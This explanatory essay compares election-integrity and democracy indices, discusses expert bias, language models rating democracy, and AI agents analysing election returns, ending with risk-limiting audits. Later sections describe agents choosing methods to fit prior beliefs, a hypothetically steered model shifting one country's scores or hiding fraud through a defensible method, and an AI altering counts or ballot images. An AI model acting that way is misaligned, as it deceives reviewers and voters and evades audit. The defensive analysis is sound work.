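A change of government would not immediately change Hungary's category. To be classed as a democracy, Hungary would need a score above 0.5 on the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI), and much of that index concerns the media and civil society, which a new government may take years to rebuild. If V-Dem eventually moved Hungary back into the democratic group, that would not show that the earlier label was wrong. Critics would need evidence that the experts had misjudged conditions before the vote, such as proof that opposition parties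 had fair access to broadcasters.

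## How the Electoral Integrity Project scores elections, and where indices disagree

Experts fill in the Perceptions of Electoral Integrity (PEI) survey about a month after each election, while they still remember it well. The scores are simple averages, which makes them easy to follow. North Korea once scored higher than North Carolina, and the dispute over that result shows what can go wrong with such an index.

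### Who answers the survey

Garnett, James and Caal-Lam (2025) explain in *Electoral Integrity Global Report 2025* that the project tries to find at least forty experts for each election. Most are political scientists who have published on the country's elections or work on them at a university. In 2024, only 10 percent of the people the project contacted completed the survey, giving 375 responses for 57 contests, an average of about 6.6 each.

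The number of respondents varies widely around the average. The American presidential election had 31. In 17 of the 54 countries that voted, the score for the latest 2024 election comes from two or three respondents, too few by V-Dem's standard.

Suppose that two experts rate an election 60 and 70. The mean is 65, and the standard error is 5 points. With only two ratings, a 95 percent confidence interval extends 12.7 standard errors in each direction, so it covers nearly the whole scale from 0 to 100. If nine experts gave ratings with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval would extend about 8 points on either side of the mean. Neither interval accounts for mistakes that all the experts share.

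### The eleven stages and the 2024 results

The table gives one of the survey's statements for each stage and the average score for elections in 2024, using the questions that the survey has asked since its early years. The project reverses the negative statements, so that a higher score is always better:

| Stage | Example of a statement | 2024 average |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral laws | The laws favoured the governing party | 57 |
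| Procedures | Elections were well managed | 66 |
| Boundaries | Boundaries favoured incumbents | 60 |
| Voter registration | The register was inaccurate | 58 |
| Party registration | Some opposition candidates could not run | 57 |
| Campaign media | TV news favoured the governing party | 48 |
| Campaign finance | Rich people bought elections | 43 |
| Voting process | Voters had a genuine choice | 65 |
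| Vote count | Votes were counted fairly | 69 |
| Results | The election triggered violent protests | 66 |
| Electoral authorities | The authorities were impartial | 59 |

The campaign gets the lowest scores and the count gets the highest, as in previous years. These averages depend on the choice of questions. In 2023, the project added questions about unequal turnout and about officials turning away voters who lacked identification. With these included, the voting process scores 52 instead of 65.

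The highest-rated elections of 2024 were Iceland's presidential and parliamentary elections and those in Finland, Lithuania and Uruguay. The lowest-rated were in Syria, Rwanda, Chad, Iran and Belarus. Four of those five had only two or three respondents, so their exact order means little. In one place the report counts 21 countries that improved and 33 that declined, and in another it counts 20 and 24, but it finds no significant worldwide trend since 2012.

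The survey did not cover every election. *Billions voted in 2024, but Electoral Integrity Project exposes cracks in global democracy* (James, Garnett and Caal-Lam, 2025) counts 74 national elections in 62 countries that year. Release 11, which contains the 2024 results, is the newest dataset on the Electoral Integrity Project's list. In October 2026, the project and International IDEA published a *Review of the 2025 Year of Elections*, with chapters on problems such as campaign finance, malpractice and violence.

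### North Carolina and North Korea

Reynolds (2016), a political scientist who had helped design the survey's method, published the newspaper article *North Carolina is no longer classified as a democracy* in December 2016. He reported that his home state's election that year had scored 58 out of 100, similar to Cuba, Indonesia and Sierra Leone. Its district boundaries scored 7, the lowest figure the project had recorded anywhere.

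Reynolds also made arguments that did not depend on the survey. One party had won about half the votes but held a veto-proof majority in the legislature. In 76 of the 170 legislative seats, the incumbent had faced no opponent from the other main party. After losing the governorship, the majority party took powers away from the incoming governor.

The statistician Andrew Gelman objected that the same survey had rated North Korea above 50 at every stage. The project's own report, *The Year in Elections, 2014* (Norris, Martínez i Coma and Grömping, 2015), lists the scores. North Korea's parliamentary election that March scored 65.3 and came 65th of 127 elections, one place behind Cuba's and two ahead of Hungary's. It scored 84 for campaign finance, 83 for voter registration and 78 for media coverage. Norway, the top country overall, scored only 74 for media coverage.

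Some of these stage scores may be clerical errors. In the same table, Bahrain's overall score is 41.9, but its eleven stage scores all lie between 47 and 71. Egypt's overall score is also below every one of its stage scores. An average of the same answers should fall between the lowest and highest stage scores, so the table probably contains mistakes for at least those two countries. North Korea's overall score of 65.3 is absurd whether or not its stage scores are correct.

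The report divided its ranking into thirds, labelled high, moderate and low integrity. North Korea's election was "moderate" only because it came in the middle third of the elections the project had rated by then. Under the same rule, the American election of 2012 counts as high, in 42nd place with a score of 70.2, and the 2014 election counts as moderate, in 45th place with 69.3. The report warns that such small differences are unlikely to be statistically significant.

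Pippa Norris, the project's founding director, published a long reply, *Constructing expert indices measuring electoral integrity* (Norris, 2017). It mainly defends the general method and mentions North Korea's election only in a footnote, explaining that the project had excluded it because too few experts responded. The 2014 report gives a response rate of 6 percent, or two or three of the about forty people invited.

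Too few responses would explain a strange score, but the project has not consistently excluded elections for that reason, since release 11 includes many with two respondents. Its rules now exclude countries where only the ruling party's candidates can appear on the ballot, which is a better reason for leaving out North Korea and also removes Cuba. In 2015, Norris and colleagues considered excluding one-party states but decided against it. They argued that legal bans are only one way to restrict competition, that parts of election administration can work well even without competition, and that scores for such countries would provide a baseline if they later opened up.

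Gelman was right that the North Korean result cast doubt on other countries' scores too. A score of 65 is obviously wrong for North Korea, but few readers could spot a similar error for Mauritania. Rwanda's 2013 parliamentary election scored 71.2, higher than either American election in the report. After Paul Kagame won nearly 99 percent of the vote in Rwanda, Gelman (2018) passed on a reader's question about whether the project still wanted to defend the country's score of 64, against 61 for the United States.

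The objection is weaker for comparisons within the United States. More than 700 political scientists answered the state survey, about 14 per state, and they had good information about elections held under the same constitution. North Carolina's very low score for boundaries may therefore be sound, even though the comparison with Cuba was not. Reynolds's headline claimed more than either the score or the comparison could show, because the survey does not classify places as democracies. Norris stressed in her reply that electoral integrity is "far from equivalent to standard notions of liberal democracy".

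### How well the scores match other evidence

Norris reports that the PEI index had a correlation of 0.82 with V-Dem's measure of electoral democracy across 140 countries, and 0.76 with a combination of the Freedom House and Polity indices across 151 countries. In a second article, *It's even worse than the news about North Carolina* (Norris, 2017), she uses V-Dem's data to support the claim that the United States had the worst elections of any Western democracy.

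These correlations are strong, but some scores can still be far off. If PEI scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a correlation of 0.82 means that predictions of PEI scores from V-Dem's would typically be off by 15 × √(1 − 0.82²), or about 8.6 points. Among 140 countries, about seven predictions would be off by more than 17 points. The correlation shows that the index orders countries roughly as V-Dem does, but it is little help in judging a single country.

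The two projects could also share mistakes, because both survey academics who read many of the same reports. For more detailed tests, Norris refers readers to several publications, including *Can experts judge elections?*, a 2015 article by Ferran Martínez i Coma and Carolien van Ham. Martínez i Coma managed the survey at the time, so the article is not an independent check.

Some of the survey's questions could be used for a stricter test because their answers can be checked against records. For example, an expert who is wrong about whether citizens abroad could vote may not know the election well. But an expert who gets this right could still misjudge whether voters had a genuine choice, and experts' backgrounds may affect such judgments. Norris found that experts based in the country, and those who said they knew the election well, gave significantly higher ratings. This could mean that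 outsiders are too harsh or that insiders are too lenient.

### What averaging hides

The original index gave all 49 questions equal weight. If experts gave an election the worst possible marks on whether opposition candidates could run and whether voters had a genuine choice, but perfect marks on the other 47 questions, it would score 47/49, or 96 out of 100. In practice, experts who gave such answers would also mark down other parts of the election, but the formula still allows good administration to make up for the absence of choice.

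Norris rejected giving some questions more weight. She argued that governments restrict competition in different ways and that any single "break in the chain" undermines integrity. The second reason is a better argument against averaging than for it, because if one break is enough to ruin an election, good scores elsewhere should not make up for it. Democracy Without Borders' account of the 2024 results similarly describes elections as only as strong as their weakest part, although the index it discusses is an average.

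The project now prefers an index with four principles: contestation, participation, deliberation and adjudication. It averages the questions in several steps, and the overall score is the mean of the four principle scores. Genuine choice is one of three equal parts of deliberation, so it now counts for 1/4 × 1/3, or 8.3 percent of the total, instead of 2 percent. Whether opposition candidates could run is one of five items in one half of contestation, so it counts for 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/5, or 2.5 percent. The imaginary election would score 89 on this index.

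The obvious alternative is to multiply. A geometric mean multiplies the eleven stage scores and takes the eleventh root, so very low scores pull it down further than they would a normal average. A stricter rule would use only the lowest stage score. The next table applies all three rules to elections from the two reports:

| Election | Average of stages | Geometric mean | Lowest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
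| North Korea 2014 | 70 | 69 | 53 |
| Singapore 2023 | 63 | 57 | 23 (boundaries) |
| United States 2024 | 57 | 53 | 17 (boundaries) |
| Hungary 2022 | 49 | 41 | 8 (boundaries) |
| Rwanda 2024 | 30 | 19 | 3 (media) |

Rwanda has no score for boundaries, so its figures leave them out. Its 88 for voter registration raises the ordinary average, but the geometric mean falls to 19 because the media, the laws and the electoral authorities all score below 10. So multiplying the scores does help to expose an election with good voter registration but little competition.

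But North Korea ranks first under all three rules. The experts who rated it did not give a very low score at any stage, so no way of combining the stages would have revealed the problem. Averaging made the index less sensitive to a lack of choice, but the experts' answers were also wrong.

The strictest rule creates new problems. It would have given North Carolina 7 points because of its district boundaries, however well the state ran the rest of the election, and it puts the United States below Singapore. That ranking may reflect higher standards for boundaries among American experts. V-Dem's model tries to adjust for such differences, but PEI just averages the answers.

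Minimum requirements, like those for V-Dem's regime categories, avoid some of these difficulties. PEI also has one, a rule against one-party ballots that it applies before calculating any scores, but this excludes only the most extreme cases. Rwanda passes because it let two opponents run against Kagame in 2024, although it barred others, including his outspoken critic Diane Rwigara. Qatar also passes, and its 2021 election scored 64, the same as Britain's in 2024. Qatar's four respondents gave it 81 for procedures and 17 for electoral laws.

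The newer index gives Rwanda a much lower score, 17. Much of the difference from the earlier scores probably comes from the new formula and a different handful of experts, although the report describes a large decline in the quality of the country's elections. Kagame won nearly 99 percent of the vote in 2017 and over 99 percent in 2024, so competition is unlikely to have collapsed in between.

### Singapore, Rwanda and Hungary in five indices

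Other indices differ from PEI partly because they measure something else. Freedom House adds points for political rights (at most 40) and civil liberties (at most 60). The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) averages five categories, only one of which covers the electoral process. Polity, an older academic dataset, scores countries from −10 to 10 by subtracting points for autocratic institutions from points for democratic ones.

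The PEI scores in the table are for each country's latest election in release 11. The Polity scores are for 2018, the last year of Polity's main series, and the other ratings are for 2024.

| Index | How it combines its parts | Singapore | Rwanda | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEI | Average of four principles | 65 | 17 | 53 |
| V-Dem | Half multiplied, half added, with minimum requirements | Electoral autocracy | Electoral autocracy | Electoral autocracy |
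| Freedom House | Sum of points | Partly free | Not free | Partly free |
| EIU | Average of five categories | Flawed democracy | Authoritarian | Flawed democracy |
| Polity | Democracy points minus autocracy points | −2 | −3 | 10 |

Singapore's PEI score is for the presidential election of September 2023. The presidency is largely ceremonial, and the party that governs has been in power since 1959. Experts gave the election 90 for procedures and 84 for its results, but 35 for the media and 29 for the electoral laws. A well-run vote for a post with little power can earn a good PEI score, while V-Dem and Polity measure how people obtain and keep the offices that hold real power.

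The EIU rates Singapore fairly well for a different reason. One of its five categories is how well the government functions, and Singapore's government is capable. An efficient civil service can help move a country from "hybrid regime" to "flawed democracy" even if the opposition's chances of winning do not improve. That may be reasonable in a broad measure of governance, but it makes the label a poor guide to whether voters could remove the ruling party.

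The widest disagreement is over Hungary. Polity gave it the highest possible score for 2018, the year V-Dem began to class it as an electoral autocracy. Polity mainly scores institutions, such as whether rulers come to power through competitive elections and whether other bodies constrain them. It has no separate component for biased television news or for a governing party that spends public money on its campaign. A government can therefore tilt elections heavily in its favor without losing points, as long as they are still contested.

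All the indices classify Rwanda as undemocratic, but they differ on how far it is from Singapore. Polity puts the two countries one point apart on its 21-point scale, while PEI puts them 48 points apart on a 100-point scale. V-Dem puts both in the same category, although its underlying scores can still distinguish them.

The indices often agree more on the details than on the overall verdict. PEI's experts gave Hungary's 2022 election 77 for the vote count, but 23 for campaign finance, 21 for the media and 8 for boundaries. V-Dem also stresses control of the press in its account of Hungary. The two projects find much the same faults, and their overall ratings differ mainly because an honest count offsets some of those faults in PEI's score.

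## Bias in human and AI assessors

V-Dem's and PEI's experts found much the same faults in Hungary's elections, but experts can also make the same mistakes. Political scientists disagree about whether such mistakes explain part of the worldwide fall in democracy scores. Language models could provide a second assessment, but they have their own biases.

### The dispute over pessimistic experts

Most of the evidence that democracy is declining worldwide comes from expert judgment. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, instead examined indicators that need little judgment, such as whether the governing party lost its last election. If leaders around the world were successfully entrenching themselves, their parties should lose elections less often.

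They found no such trend. The share of elections that governing parties lost rose between 1980 and 2000, then stayed roughly level. Winners' shares of votes and seats fell, if anything. Leaders reached a term limit 234 times between 2000 and 2018. In 60 of those cases the leader seriously tried to evade the limit, and 34 succeeded, but the rate showed no clear trend. The evidence on the press was mixed. Governments have jailed more journalists since about 2000, but the number of journalists murdered has fallen since about 2008.

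Little and Meng combined twelve indicators into an index. In 2020 it was almost as high as it had ever been, although the average V-Dem and Freedom House scores had fallen modestly. They suggest that experts' standards may have changed:

change in average score = real change in democracy + change in the experts' shared bias

V-Dem's measurement model adjusts for strict experts, but it assumes that each expert's strictness stays constant over time. If years of news about democratic decline made all the experts stricter, scores would fall even if nothing else had changed.

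Another possibility is that leaders have switched to subtler methods, which experts notice but simple indicators miss. Little and Meng reply that subtle methods, if they work, should still help governments win elections. They acknowledge that governments could have become less popular while cheating more, so that the two effects cancelled out, but they know of no evidence for this.

Election losses are also an insensitive measure of democratic decline. If governing parties normally lose a third of elections, and democratic decline halves their risk of losing in 32 of 180 countries, the worldwide loss rate would fall only from 33.3 to 30.4 percent. That drop is smaller than the standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points expected from chance alone in 180 elections. A flat rate is therefore evidence against a massive global decline, but there could easily be a serious decline in thirty countries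 without a detectable change in the rate.

### V-Dem's reply

In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues defend the expert scores. The ten authors include the director of the V-Dem Institute. They argue that Little and Meng's indicators mostly register blatant abuses. For example, one indicator rates legislative elections on a seven-point scale, but the first five levels all describe cases where the opposition has no seats, so a government could do a lot of damage to its rivals without losing a point.

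Some indicators can even raise a country's score as it becomes less democratic. The index gives countries credit for having term limits, but Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted them in Turkey while centralising power. Objective data also involve more judgment than the name suggests. In one of the datasets that Little and Meng used, two people coding the same election agreed 83 percent of the time on average.

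Knutsen and colleagues also looked for signs that experts had grown more pessimistic. If every expert had become stricter, scores should have fallen almost everywhere. But between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index fell significantly in 32 countries, rose significantly in 11 and showed no significant change in more than 100. Scores for freedom of expression and civil society also fell more often than scores for vote buying, and it is not obvious why general pessimism would cause that difference.

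This is good evidence against a large, uniform bias but weaker evidence against a small one, because V-Dem's experts choose from a few fixed answers. A slightly stricter expert will still give the top answer to a country that comfortably deserves it, but may choose the lower answer for a country near the border between two. Slightly stricter standards would therefore barely change the scores of the most democratic countries. Knutsen and colleagues did find few declines among those countries and more among countries with intermediate scores, but real decline could produce the same pattern.

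They also checked whether experts had lowered their old ratings, which V-Dem allows. Fewer than 1.4 percent had changed any earlier rating since 2019, and those who did were not systematically more pessimistic. But an expert who has become stricter might apply the new standard only to new years, which would produce a false decline without any revisions.

Knutsen and colleagues concede that the measurement model probably could not correct for a change shared by all of a country's experts. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked new experts who rate recent years to also rate selected dates going back to 1900. This should encourage them to judge the present against the country's own history.

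### Testing the experts' mood

Little and Meng had suggested that alarm about American politics might influence experts, many of whom live in the United States. Gorokhovskaia (2024), in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, replied for Freedom House that most of its analysts live elsewhere. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, estimated democracy scores from observable facts and found no change or, at most, a modest decline in the world average. Two of the four researchers had also co-written V-Dem's reply, so this result does not simply follow the division between the two camps. In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) write that everyone in the debate agrees that democracy is declining in at least some countries.

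A later experiment, *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025), tested whether experts' pessimism about global democracy affects how they see their own countries. It surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those who rated countries in 2024. 88 percent of the respondents thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. About half of the respondents, chosen at random, answered a question about global democracy before one about their own country. If pessimism carries over, this order should have made their answers about their own country more negative.

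The table shows the average answers on a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement):

| Trend in the expert's own country | Country questions first | Global question first | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The reminder made experts significantly more pessimistic about restaurants but not about democracy. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can keep their general mood out of their judgments about the subject they know best. However, the interval for democracy includes −0.08, so the effect on democracy could be as large as the effect on restaurants. The experiment also may not have changed experts' mood much, since it only reminded them of something most already believed.

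Marquardt and colleagues then compared experts' views of the world with the ratings they had given V-Dem. Among experts on the same country, those who were more pessimistic about the world had recorded slightly worse changes since 2012. The researchers used this relationship to simulate ratings on the items in V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index. On a scale with a total length of 1, simulated experts as pessimistic as the real ones recorded a typical change of −0.03, while simulated experts who were optimistic to the same degree recorded +0.04.

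Marquardt and colleagues describe this as a minor effect, and it is far too small to explain a collapse like Hungary's. But neutral experts would presumably fall about halfway between the two groups and record almost no change. The average change the surveyed experts recorded on these items was also −0.03, so a bias of this size could account for all of it. The relationship may not be causal, though, since an expert who sees one country declining may conclude that the world is declining too. The evidence that particular countries have become less democratic is therefore much stronger than the evidence about the world average, where even a small shared bias matters.

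### Language models as democracy coders

Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, tested whether language models could help rate countries on democracy. They gave 54 of V-Dem's questions to GPT-4o, which was then the main model behind ChatGPT, and Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. The models rated 171 countries for 2023, using the same questions and answer scales as the experts. V-Dem published its 2023 scores after the cutoff dates for both models' training data, so the models could not have copied them.

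For each country, the researchers calculated the correlation between a model's answers and V-Dem's scores. The average was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama. The correlation measures how well a model distinguishes the stronger and weaker parts of a country's political system. It does not show whether the model's scores are too high or too low overall, because a rater who scored everything one point too high would still have a perfect correlation.

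Both models had a consistent lean. GPT-4o scored countries 0.28 points lower than the experts on average and gave lower scores to about 80 percent of countries. Llama scored countries 0.50 points higher than the experts on average and gave higher scores to 97 percent of countries.

Differences of this size could change a country's regime category. V-Dem classifies a country as a democracy only if its score for free and fair elections is above 2. If the same differences applied to that question, GPT-4o would turn a score of 2.2 into about 1.9, and Llama would turn a 1.6 into 2.1.

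Experts generally disagree more about poor and undemocratic countries, and the models were least helpful where disagreement was greatest. The experts' answers to a question had an average standard deviation of about 0.25 points for Switzerland and Denmark, compared with about 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya. Both models closely matched the experts where the experts agreed with one another, but as disagreement grew, GPT-4o became more pessimistic and Llama more optimistic.

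Weidmann and colleagues call these gaps differences rather than errors because nobody knows the true scores. In a difficult case, one of the models could be closer to the truth than the experts. But when the two models disagree, at least one must be wrong, and without other evidence a researcher would not know which to trust.

Averaging the two models' ratings reduced the gap to about 0.1 points ((−0.28 + 0.50)/2 = 0.11) because one model's ratings happened to be pessimistic and the other's optimistic. Averaging two sets of pessimistic ratings would leave most of the bias in place. V-Dem's measurement model could adjust for a language model that rated every country equally strictly, but GPT-4o's strictness varied from country to country.

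### Newer models and recent changes

Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated the test in autumn 2026 with three newer models and 53 of the questions. JEV, a commercial model, chooses among fixed answers and gives a probability for each instead of writing text. GPT-6 Luna is a mid-tier model from OpenAI, and Qwen3.8-27B is one that anyone can download. All three answered from memory, without searching for information. The table compares them with the original models on about 9,000 scores:

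| Model | Average correlation with V-Dem | Average difference from V-Dem | Exact matches, all scores | Exact matches, scores that changed since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.68 | −0.16 | 54% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 | −0.09 | 52% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 | −0.17 | 51% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | −0.28 | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 46% | 29% |

The newer models' scores are all slightly pessimistic, so averaging them would not cancel out the bias. These models also all did much worse on the 877 scores that had changed since the previous year, where they did about as well as GPT-4o.

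This is a serious weakness in a tool for detecting democratic decline, because users most want to know about the changes. A rater who copied V-Dem's 2022 scores would match 90 percent of its 2023 scores and miss every change. High overall agreement is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect when a country's democracy is declining.

The models may have relied on a country's long-standing reputation. Another possible explanation is that scores often change when a country is borderline between two answers, and such cases are hard for any rater. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing the changed scores with unchanged ones that were equally borderline.

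Denney and DiGiuseppe also warn that the newer models may partly be recalling V-Dem's published scores. V-Dem had already published its 2023 scores when developers trained these models, but not when they trained GPT-4o or Llama. The newer models' agreement with the experts may therefore not be independent evidence that the experts are right. A fairer test would use scores V-Dem published after the models' training ended.

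### AI agents as fraud analysts

AI agents can also analyse election returns, writing their own code and choosing their own methods. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) tested whether the country's name affected the conclusions of four agents: GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic), Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) and GLM-5.2.

Yang first asked each agent which of two elections was more likely to have involved fraud, repeating the question with different pairs and wordings. All four agents rated Venezuela's 2024 election as more suspect than the American one.

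The agents then received artificial returns from about 12,000 to 16,000 reporting units, including results from earlier elections and another race on the same ballot. In the prompt, Yang told the agents that the returns came from the United States, Venezuela or an unnamed country X, and changed the labels in the data to match but kept the numbers the same. Yang created ten versions of the data and ran each agent five times on every version under every label, for 600 runs in total.

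Every version contained fraud that had increased the winner's lead by about 0.9 percentage points of the two main candidates' combined vote but had not changed who won. If those candidates had 10 million votes between them, the fraud would have added 90,000 votes to the lead, which could be done by switching 45,000 votes from the loser to the winner.

Agents had to estimate the effect and say whether it was larger than 0.5 points. The correct answer was always yes, but Yang designed the data so that only some defensible methods would recover the true figure. Others would give an estimate below 0.5 or one that was not clearly different from zero.

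The agents were most likely to find fraud above the threshold when the label was Venezuela and least likely when it was the United States, with country X in between. They also estimated a larger effect for Venezuela than for the United States. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent agent. The label did not change its yes-or-no answers in Yang's medical and military forecasting tasks, but had a limited effect in the election task.

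An agent can reasonably reach different conclusions from the same numbers in different countries, because the base rate of fraud differs between them. But a reader may mistake the agent's conclusion for a neutral summary of the data and apply the base rate again. Suppose that the agent and the reader both initially think there is a 5 percent chance of serious fraud, and that the returns are four times as likely with fraud as without it. The agent should raise its estimate to 17 percent. If the reader assumes that the agent started from even odds, 17 percent looks like evidence against fraud, and the reader's own estimate falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent, even though the returns were evidence of fraud.

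Yang also found signs that some agents chose their methods to fit what they already believed. The best evidence comes from the medical task, in which agents looked for a link between cancer and either alcohol or COVID-19 vaccination. In one dataset, a flawed method hid a real harm. GLM-5.2 preferred that method in 72 percent of runs about vaccination and 40 percent of runs about alcohol. In another dataset, the flawed method showed a harm that did not exist, and GLM-5.2 preferred it in 20 percent of runs about alcohol and none about vaccination. The evidence was weaker in the election task.

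More precise instructions reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. In the medical task, GLM-5.2 found a harmful effect 88 percentage points more often for alcohol than for vaccination. The gap fell to 54 points when Yang specified which effect to estimate and which variables came after the exposure. For an election, analysts could also choose the method in advance and hide the country's name, but an agent might still recognise real returns from the number of precincts or the pattern of past results.

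### When experts and analysts rely on the same models

None of these studies measured how much election experts rely on language models in their ordinary work, and none tested a model that someone had deliberately steered. The dangers of relying on the same models are therefore an inference from how the measurements work, not a finding.

The first danger is that errors become correlated. If n raters make errors with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two raters' errors is ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of:

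σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

If five raters make independent errors with a standard deviation of σ = 1, the standard error of their average rating is 0.45. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8 because they all consult the same model, the standard error is 0.92, hardly better than a single rater's. Even a thousand such raters would only reduce it to 0.89.

V-Dem's measurement model, which gives less weight to experts who often disagree with the rest, could make this worse. If four of a country's five experts took their answers from the same language model and the fifth relied on local contacts, the fifth would tend to count for less. The published uncertainty interval could become narrower even as the score became less accurate.

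Using models from different companies may not be enough to correct for bias. GPT-4o and the three newer models all gave lower scores than V-Dem's experts, and all four of Yang's agents rated Venezuela as more suspect than the United States. The experts' sources could be a problem too, because an expert might check a model's answer against a news summary and a translated court ruling without knowing that the same model had produced both.

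Anyone who could steer a widely used model could exploit this dependence. V-Dem keeps its experts' names secret, but that would not protect experts who consulted the steered model themselves. The model could answer normally about most countries and shift its answers about one country by 0.3 points. This would be hard to notice because the shift is about the size of GPT-4o's ordinary difference from the experts. V-Dem's invented cases would not reveal it either, since they don't name a country.

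In Yang's election data, a steered AI fraud analyst could report no serious fraud without inventing any numbers, by choosing a defensible method whose estimate fell below 0.5 points. A reviewer who checked the code might find nothing wrong. To detect the steering, the reviewer would have to try other methods or rerun the agent on the same returns under a different country's name. If the reviewer used the same model for these checks, its answers could be steered too.

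As a precaution, V-Dem and similar projects could ask experts whether they used a language model and which one. They could then compare the model users' ratings with those of people who worked without one. A gap between the groups would show that the experts' agreement cannot simply be taken as evidence of accuracy, though it would not show which group was right.

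## What election returns would show if an AI steered the count or the voters

An AI could steer an election by changing the votes that officials report or by changing how people vote, and both could produce the same returns. The paper ballots would contradict the published result if the count had been altered, but would match it if the AI had persuaded people to vote for the winner.

### Why false returns can pass every test

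A forensic test uses only the published numbers, so identical numbers give identical results. Altered returns may look like those of an ordinary honest election, with unremarkable digits, turnout and regional differences. If such returns are about as likely with fraud as without it, then by Bayes's rule they leave the odds of fraud about where they were. A more sophisticated test wouldn't help, because the returns don't contain the information needed to distinguish the two cases.

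False returns would still have to agree with records that the AI did not control, such as earlier results, opinion polls and observers' quick counts. Polls are a weak check. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that they underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races in the November 2026 American midterms. An error that large would hide a two-point change to the count.

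Comparing paper ballots with the reported count is a much stricter check, because the analyst has two records of the same votes and doesn't need a theory of what honest returns look like.

### Risk-limiting audits

In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If it never does, they count all the ballots by hand, and that count replaces the reported result. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit leaves a wrong winner in place. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (2012) stresses that this limit holds whatever made the result wrong. With a 5 percent risk limit, if the reported winner had actually lost, the audit would lead to a full hand count at least 95 percent of the time, whether the cause was a faulty scanner, a corrupt official or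 an AI.

The simplest kind, a ballot-polling audit, keeps a running score. Suppose candidate A reportedly beat candidate B by 55 percent to 45. The score starts at 1. Each sampled ballot for A multiplies it by 1.1, each one for B multiplies it by 0.9, and the audit stops if the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit of 5 percent. If the candidates had really tied, the two multiplications would be equally likely and the score would not grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching 20 would be at most 1 in 20. If A had lost, the chance would be even lower.

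If the reported result is right, A's ballots outnumber B's and the score tends to rise. With a margin of m, written as a fraction, its natural logarithm rises by about m²/2 per ballot, and it has to rise by ln(1/risk) in total. The average number of ballots is therefore about:

2 ln(1/risk) / m²

For a margin of 10 points and a risk limit of 5 percent, this is 2 × 3.0 / 0.01, or about 600 ballots. The number rises steeply as the margin shrinks:

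| Reported margin | Average number of ballots at 5% risk |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 150 |
| 10 points | 600 |
| 5 points | 2,400 |
| 2 points | 15,000 |
| 1 point | 60,000 |

An unlucky audit can need several times the average number of ballots. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) lists sample sizes for American states. With an established method, an audit needs 181 ballots in Alabama for a margin of 28.75 points and 96,608 in Florida for a margin of 1.24 points. The paper's own method roughly halves both numbers, but Florida still needs about 500 times as many ballots as Alabama.

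Officials can save far more work if the voting system records how it read each ballot, because they can then compare each sampled ballot with its own record instead of only noting which candidate got the vote. Stark (2023) calculates that a version of this method could confirm a presidential result in California with about 70 ballots, while an audit that compares whole batches would need about 26,700.

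Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that James Talarico had won the Senate race by about 1.19 million votes, or 12 points. The sample a ballot-polling audit needs depends on the margin and hardly at all on the size of the electorate. By the formula, a 12-point margin needs about 416 ballots on average, even though the state counted roughly ten million. This answers the broadcaster Lara Logan's complaint that the audit, which she called "worse than useless," would examine only a fraction of the votes.

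Logan also wanted an investigation into whether the voters were eligible. A risk-limiting audit can't show whether they were, because an ineligible voter's ballot looks like any other.

### When the paper or the sample is unreliable

An audit also can't correct for replaced ballots like those in Vlasikha. The 2012 paper says that unless there is strong evidence that the paper trail is accurate, a risk-limiting audit is "mere theater." Officials therefore need to check the trail first, in a compliance audit. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (2023) mentions possible checks such as inspecting custody records and security videos, and comparing the number of signatures in the poll books with the number of votes cast.

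The audit also needs a sample that nobody can rig. Officials draw it from a ballot manifest, which lists the containers and the number of ballots in each. If the manifest leaves out a box, no ballot in that box can be drawn. If the people or software behind an altered count could also choose which ballots to check, the audit would prove nothing. Texas officials chose their sample by rolling 20 ten-sided dice in public. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences of rolls, so nobody could have known the sample in advance.

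These precautions matter more if the suspect is an AI with access to election software. A program that altered the count might also alter the scanned images of ballots, so people checking those images still depend on the software, while people reading the paper by hand do not. American guidelines require new voting systems to be "software independent", which, as MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits* explains, means that an undetected software fault must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the result. Moscow's electronic votes, which have no paper and no published precinct returns, fall far short of this standard.

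Most of the United States has paper records of votes but uses them less rigorously. In August 2026, seven states required risk-limiting audits and 36 required traditional audits, according to the MIT Election Lab. Traditional audits usually check a fixed share of precincts or machines, which may be more than enough for a landslide but too little for a close race.

### A two-point shift in every precinct

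Now suppose that nobody touches the count, and an AI persuades two of every 100 voters to switch from candidate B to candidate A. This invented town has five precincts with 1,000 registered voters each:

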